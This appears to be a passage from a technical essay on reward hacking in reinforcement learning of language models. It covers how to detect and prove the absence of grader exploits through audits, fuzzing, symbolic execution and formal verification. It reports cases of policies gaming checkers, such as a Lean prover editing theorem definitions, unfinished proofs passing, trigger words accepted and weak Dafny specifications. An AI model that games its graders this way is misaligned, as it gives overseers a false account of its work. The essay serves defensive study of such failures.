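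Training on the original tests did little damage to the model. Policies trained on them earned 8.37 points more reward than policies trained on the extra tests, but scored 0.20 percentage points lower on 292 new problems. The upper limit on this difference was 0.75 points, half the difference Zhang had decided in advance to treat as harmless. Incorrect programs also stayed at about 15% of all rewarded programs from the first quarter of training to the last.

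Zhang's explanation is that training selected mistakes the model was already making and did not teach it new ones. Among programs that passed the original tests, untrained models produced the characteristic wrong output at least as often as trained ones on nine of the 11 problems with the most persistent errors. The wrong programs also had no common trick for training to reinforce, whereas a checker that rewards the word "python" provides one. On the problem with the most rewarded errors, all 55 truly wrong programs were different.

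Two other small models were tested, and the rank correlation was 0.81 for the one from the DeepSeek family and 0.70 for the one from the Llama family. Truly wrong code made up 45% and 63% of their rewarded errors, respectively. Zhang trained both again for 800 steps and saw no increase in exploitation, though only the DeepSeek runs had enough data to detect a modest one.

The result covers models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, mostly trained for 400 steps on short problems. Zhang's figures imply about 16 programs per step, or 6,400 in a run. An exploit with a probability of one in 100,000 per program would have had a 6% chance of appearing in a run, so the experiment was unlikely to test what happens when a policy produces one.

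The audit can miss errors in a similar way. Training later exposed rewarded errors on 74 problems that the audit had rated clean. One problem rated clean had only four audit samples that passed the original tests, so few that Zhang calculates its true leakiness could have been as high as 60%.

### Longer runs and stronger policies

Other experiments did find exploitation that grew or appeared late. In the logic-puzzle training by Helff and colleagues, it began around step 250. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that planted eight biases in language-model judges. Policies began to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 steps, and took longer with biases less connected to the task. Another study used a weak judge to grade medical answers. Among the criteria it newly credited, the share that the response did not meet rose from 39% to 65% during training. There was no such trend with a strong judge.

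More training steps don't always lead to an exploit. Two of the eight planted biases were never exploited. In another study, models could earn the reward by overwriting their own test program, but only two of eight learned to do so. When researchers first trained six models on a set of examples in which 1.2% contained the trick, two of the six began using it within 100 steps.

Steps are also a poor unit for comparing these results. Egashira and colleagues drew 256 responses per step, so 25 of their steps produced about as many responses as one of Zhang's 400-step runs. In their experiments, a checker that accepted approximately correct sums was passing nearly all of the models' wrong answers by about step 50. A report that a policy found no exploit should therefore give the number of responses as well as the number of steps.

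A stronger policy can also make the oracle less reliable. Gupta and Joshi cite a grader without reference answers that rejected 68% of wrong responses from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one. In a separate exploratory test, Zhang had DeepSeek-V4-Pro read programs and distinguish correct ones from incorrect ones that had been rewarded. Given one of each, it would rank the correct program higher about 89% of the time when a small model had written them, but only 62% of the time when it had written them itself. A second large model did no better on the same programs, so the drop is more likely due to subtler mistakes than to the judge favouring its own work. A search that relies on such a judge can find fewer grader errors as the policy improves, even if the grader accepts more wrong work.

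### When to search

A search before training is most informative about mistakes the policy already makes often. Zhang's audit needed only 16 programs per problem because it sampled the model about to be trained, on that model's training problems. The rewarded errors were concentrated, and repairing the 18 worst test suites would have removed about half of them. A fuzzer would have shown less directly where this policy would earn undeserved reward.

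Rarer exploits are easier to find with a searcher that differs from the policy. A language model told to cheat, or a fuzzer that records comparisons, may find in a hundred tries something that the policy would write once in a million. The searcher's success rate is a poor estimate of the policy's, but the exploit is useful whatever its source. A tester with access to the policy's weights can also calculate how likely the policy is to write a given text. This works best for short triggers, such as an opening phrase, because the exact wording of any long response is very improbable.

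A clean result from such a searcher is reassuring if the searcher is at least as capable as the policy will become, has at least the same access to the environment, and uses an oracle that can detect the exploits in question. The result is less reassuring if the training run will draw far more samples than the search did, or if the policy will seldom earn reward by doing the task as intended.

Because training changes the policy, the developer should repeat the search on saved versions of it. If a person reads 300 randomly chosen accepted responses from one version and finds none wrong, then at most about 1% of that version's accepted responses are wrong, at 95% confidence. This bound can stop holding within the next few hundred updates. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting a grader's error rates on the policy's own outputs at both the start and the end of training.

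Correct grading during the run can also limit the damage. Egashira and colleagues replaced their faulty checker with an exact one on every tenth step. This brought the model close to its normal score when the errors had only stalled learning. To prevent the collapse caused by "python", they had to use the exact checker on every second step. In most cases the models still learned to produce the trigger every time, but they also did the sums correctly.

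## When can the absence of an exploit be proved?

A proof that a grader accepts no wrong response would cover every possible response, so it would still hold if the policy changed, whereas a limit based on sampling may not. Such proofs are possible for some graders, but a tester can get one from test results only if they already know something about the program.

### What a finite set of tests can establish

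In 1975 John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart argued, in *Toward a theory of test data selection*, that tests can demonstrate the absence of errors if the rule for choosing them has two properties. Zhu, Hall and May, in *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, give the definitions:

- The rule is reliable if a program that passes one set of tests satisfying the rule also passes every other such set.
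- The rule is valid if, for every error in a program, some set of tests satisfying the rule reveals it.

If a rule has both properties, a program that passes one test set satisfying the rule would pass every such set, and any error would make it fail at least one. For the 5/4 checker, the rule "execute both branches" is valid, because the inputs "15/4" and "hello" satisfy it and reveal the fault. But the rule isn't reliable, because "5/4" and "hello" also satisfy it, and the checker handles both correctly.

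Howden (1976), in *Reliability of the Path Analysis Testing Strategy*, proved that no algorithm can choose, for every program, a set of tests that is certain to reveal an error if there is one. Such a set always exists, though, because a single failing input exposes a faulty program. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) gives examples of programs that defeat fixed tests. One counts down from a number d and misbehaves at step 2d + 3, so a tester who watches 1,000 steps will miss the fault if d is 499. Another returns 0 on every input except one, on which it runs forever.

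Reading the code does not solve the general problem either. Suppose a grader runs some program P and accepts any response if P finishes. The line that accepts a wrong answer is reachable exactly when P halts, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this for all programs. Reachability is therefore undecidable in general, so no tool can give the right answer for every grader, though a proof about a particular grader may still be possible.

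An assumption about the program can make finite testing sufficient. *Finiteness and Bounds of Complete Test Point Sets for Program Verification* (1976) proves that if a program is known to belong to a finite set of candidates, finitely many tests can establish whether it is equivalent to a correct program in the set. Chow's *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines* instead restricts the problem to control structures with a fixed number of states. Many programs that check only the format of an answer have this structure. If two finite-state machines with m and n states give different results for some string, they also do so for one with fewer than m + n characters.

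### Testing every input up to a size

A tester can also make the set of inputs finite and run all of them. Take answers that consist of an optional minus sign, one to three digits, a slash, and one to three more digits. There are 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 ways to write each number, so the grammar contains

2 × 1,110 × 1,110 = 2,464,200 answers.

| Maximum digits in each number | Possible answers | Time at one millisecond each |
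|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 0.2 seconds |
| 3 | 2,464,200 | 41 minutes |
| 6 | about 2.5 trillion | 78 years |

Exact arithmetic gives the right verdict for every answer, so the tester also has a complete oracle. With up to three digits, the 5/4 checker wrongly accepts 24,625 answers and wrongly rejects 251. A grader that made no mistakes on this test would be correct for the whole grammar, with no confidence level needed.

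Extending the result to larger inputs requires an assumption. According to the small-scope hypothesis, a faulty program usually fails on some small input. *Testing data types implementations from algebraic specifications* (2008) states a stronger version, the regularity hypothesis, under which a program that passes every test up to a certain size passes all larger tests too.

The hypothesis works well for the repaired 5/4 checker, which accepts a long list of fractions if one of them is right. A list of two one-digit fractions is enough to expose this, and there are only 10,000 such lists. The hypothesis fails for the checker that Xin found accepting 10,001 in place of 10,000. A tester could try all 100 million pairs of whole numbers up to 9,999 as the answer key and the response without finding this fault. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) mentions bugs in open-source libraries that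 appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes.

### Asking a solver for an exploit

Symbolic execution can cover an unlimited number of inputs at once. A tool runs the program on a symbol s that stands for any input, and records the condition s must satisfy for execution to follow each path (the path condition). The 5/4 checker has two paths, acceptance if s contains "5/4" and refusal otherwise.

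To search for a wrong acceptance, the tester adds a statement of what makes a response wrong and asks a constraint solver for an input that meets all the conditions. For responses of the form "The answer is n/d.", the query is

s = "The answer is n/d." and s contains "5/4" and (d = 0 or 4n ≠ 5d).

One solution is n = 15 and d = 4. Suppose the developer then rewrites the checker to read n and d as numbers and accept the response if 4n = 5d. The new query is

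4n = 5d and (d = 0 or 4n ≠ 5d).

The only solution is n = 0 and d = 0, so the rewritten checker accepts "0/0". A checker for any other fraction would accept it too if it compared numbers this way, so a policy could give the same answer to every question. The earlier Hypothesis test would have missed this because its denominators started at 1. Once the developer adds the condition d ≠ 0, the query has no solution, which proves that the checker's comparison is right for integers of any size.

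Concolic execution combines symbolic execution with ordinary runs. The tool might start with "hello", record that this string does not contain "5/4", negate that condition, and use a solver to find a string that does contain it. These two runs cover both branches. Like a coverage-guided fuzzer, the tool then has no branches left to explore unless the harness includes a check for wrong acceptances.

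Both techniques run into path explosion, the rapid growth in the number of paths as inputs get longer. If a checker reads a response one character at a time and branches on whether each character is a digit, a 100-character response has 2¹⁰⁰ possible paths, or about 10³⁰. The tool can stop at a shorter length, but its result holds only up to that length. Solvers also fail on some conditions, such as those that require inverting a cryptographic hash. A concolic tool can replace a difficult term with its value from the current run and continue, but it no longer considers every input on that path. These limits make a complete analysis unlikely for a grader that passes free text to a large algebra library.

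### Narrowing what the grader accepts

A developer can make a proof much easier by having the grader refuse anything outside a small language:

```
import re

def grade(response):
    m = re.fullmatch(r"(-?[0-9]{1,3})/([0-9]{1,3})", response)
    if m is None:
        return 0
    n, d = int(m[1]), int(m[2])
    return int(d != 0 and 4 * n == 5 * d)
```

This grader can accept only the 2,464,200 strings counted above, so the 41-minute test covers every response it could accept, provided that Python's pattern matching works correctly. The first check rejects lists of fractions and sentences that mention 5/4 in passing. It also rejects "The answer is 5/4.", because strict graders usually reject some correct answers too.

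Developers have proved much larger accept-or-reject programs correct. *Keel* (2026) describes a verified proof checker for the Linux kernel, which reads certificates that accompany small programs and must reject any certificate with an invalid step. The proof covers every input but assumes that the compiler and some other components work correctly. To test those components, Keel's developers fuzzed it with about 64 million certificates and saw no crashes, hangs or memory errors. An older checker without such a proof had several bugs, two of which only the fuzzing revealed. Keel also helps with differential testing. If the older checker accepts a step that Keel rejects, either the older checker is wrong or the step is valid but outside Keel's specification.

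### Rewards from proof checkers

In theorem proving, a proof checker can serve as the grader. The policy writes a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks each step. Slides from Lean (2026) list three kernels besides the standard one, so a developer can compare their results.

Policies have still found exploits in the software around the kernel. Wang, Zhang and colleagues trained a 560-billion-parameter model on Lean proofs, as they report in *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026). Around step 80, the share of attempts that passed suddenly shot up. The grader checked that the file compiled and that the target theorem still had its original wording, but the policy could edit everything else in the file, including the definitions that gave the theorem its meaning. The developers added a check that parses the file and looks for forbidden components, then resumed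 training from step 80. They compared the two resulting models on 1,024 training problems:

| Checks passed | Model that learned to cheat | Model trained with the added check |
|---|---|---|
| File compiles | 97.9% | 69.8% |
| Also keeps the target theorem | 97.6% | 68.6% |
| Also has no forbidden components | 27.9% | 48.7% |

The retrained model's apparent success rate was much lower, but it produced more valid proofs. About a fifth of its files still passed the old checks but failed the new one.

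In an earlier case, a model's apparent new skill depended at least partly on a bug in one version of Lean, which let some unfinished proofs compile without the usual warning. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (2025) reported that a model with 7 billion parameters had solved 13 university competition problems that its 671-billion-parameter counterpart could not. *LeanTree* (2025) then pointed out that two of the published proofs used `apply?`, a command that searches for a useful lemma and leaves the proof unfinished. Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, checked which axioms the smaller model's proofs depended on. With 128 attempts per problem, they discarded 8 apparent successes from ordinary sampling and 19 from a tree search. All had compiled and passed a text search for the word that marks a gap in a proof.

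Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a more direct route to a false proof. Lean's logical definition of a string operation returned an empty string where the compiled code returned the whole string. Anyone who accepted compiled code as evidence in a proof could derive a contradiction from the mismatch, and then prove any statement. The mismatch was not a kernel bug, and Lean's developers have fixed it.

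A grader based on Lean therefore needs to control the theorem's definitions and allow only a fixed list of axioms. The kernel's soundness doesn't help if the policy can change what the kernel checks.

### Specifications that wrong programs satisfy

Proof checkers can also grade programs. In the language Dafny, a developer writes a specification of what must be true of a method's inputs and outputs, and a solver checks that the code meets it for every valid input. A wrong program can still pass if the specification is too loose.

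*DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes strong specifications from weak ones. Let Q(x, y) mean that the specification allows output y for input x. A specification is strong if exactly one y satisfies Q for each valid x, and weak if more than one does for some x. Of the 3,910 Dafny-verified methods they examined, 3,323 (85%) had weak specifications.

One method calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too long. Its specification, which the benchmark had labelled strong, requires only that the result is not negative, so Dafny also verifies a version whose whole body is `result := 0`. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original returns 462 and the replacement returns 0.

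Silva and colleagues found such cases by combining mutation testing with property-based testing. They mutated each method, kept the mutants that Dafny still verified, and used Hypothesis to find an input on which a mutant and the original gave different results. To prove that a specification is strong, they had Dafny show from the specification alone that two calls with the same input must return the same output. Their results contradicted 16.3% of the benchmarks' labels. In the hand-labelled set, 19 of the 20 disagreements were specifications marked strong that turned out to be weak.

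A weak specification is sometimes correct, because some tasks have several right answers. If a task asks for any prime factor of 12, both 2 and 3 should pass. A strong specification can still be wrong if it requires a single output that nobody wanted.

*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle et al., 2026) shows that a high verification rate can mean little. The researchers reproduced a published system that writes programs in Dafny and ran it on HumanEval. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those accepted contained no formal specification of their output, so Dafny checked only properties such as termination. The researchers' own system required every program to refer to a separate specification, yet 11.5% and 14.8% of the verified programs on two benchmarks failed hidden tests. Some of those failures may come from faulty tests, as in the benchmarks discussed earlier.

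Weak specifications can also arise without any attempt to cheat. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) describes a specification for convolution, a way of combining two lists of numbers, that fixes only the length of the result, so a list of zeros of the right length would satisfy it. *Re:Form* (2025), which used reinforcement learning to train models to write Dafny, attributed 60 of the 115 failures it analysed to weak specifications and 4 to trivial ones.

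### What a proof covers

A fuzzing harness can serve as a specification. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports a collaboration with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Lim and colleagues explain that the system takes a library's existing fuzzing harness and proves that the harness never crashes on any input under 64 megabytes. The proof also covers any further checks in the harness. If a checker were written in C, a harness could be made to crash whenever the checker accepts a response whose last number is not 5/4. The system could then, in principle, prove that the checker never accepts such a response.

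But the theorem covers only what the harness does. Lim and colleagues construct a small library whose harness opens a data stream, reads from it once and closes it. The system can prove that this harness never crashes. A program using the same library that reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte stream still runs 16 bytes past the end. Similarly, a grader's harness that tests one response at a time could miss a fault that depends on what an earlier response left in memory.

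The proof also depends on a model of the processor and operating system, and on the program that checks the proof. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes 105.8 million fuzzing runs on a compression library written in Lean. The runs found no memory errors in the library's own code, but they found a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, which the proofs assume is correct, and a crash in a file parser that the proofs did not cover. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) reports that fuzzing has also exposed bugs in Dafny's verifier and compiler. If a compiler silently produces wrong code, the compiled program may not have the properties proved about its source.

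Even a complete proof about the short grader above would show only that it returns 1 for strings whose value is 5/4. The policy might still have copied the answer from a file or changed the recorded reward after the grader ran, which is why the grader needs to be separate from the policy's workspace. If the developer wanted to teach addition, a correct number is only evidence that the policy can add. Nobody has a formal definition of helpfulness, so there is no theorem to prove about a judge that scores how helpful an essay is.
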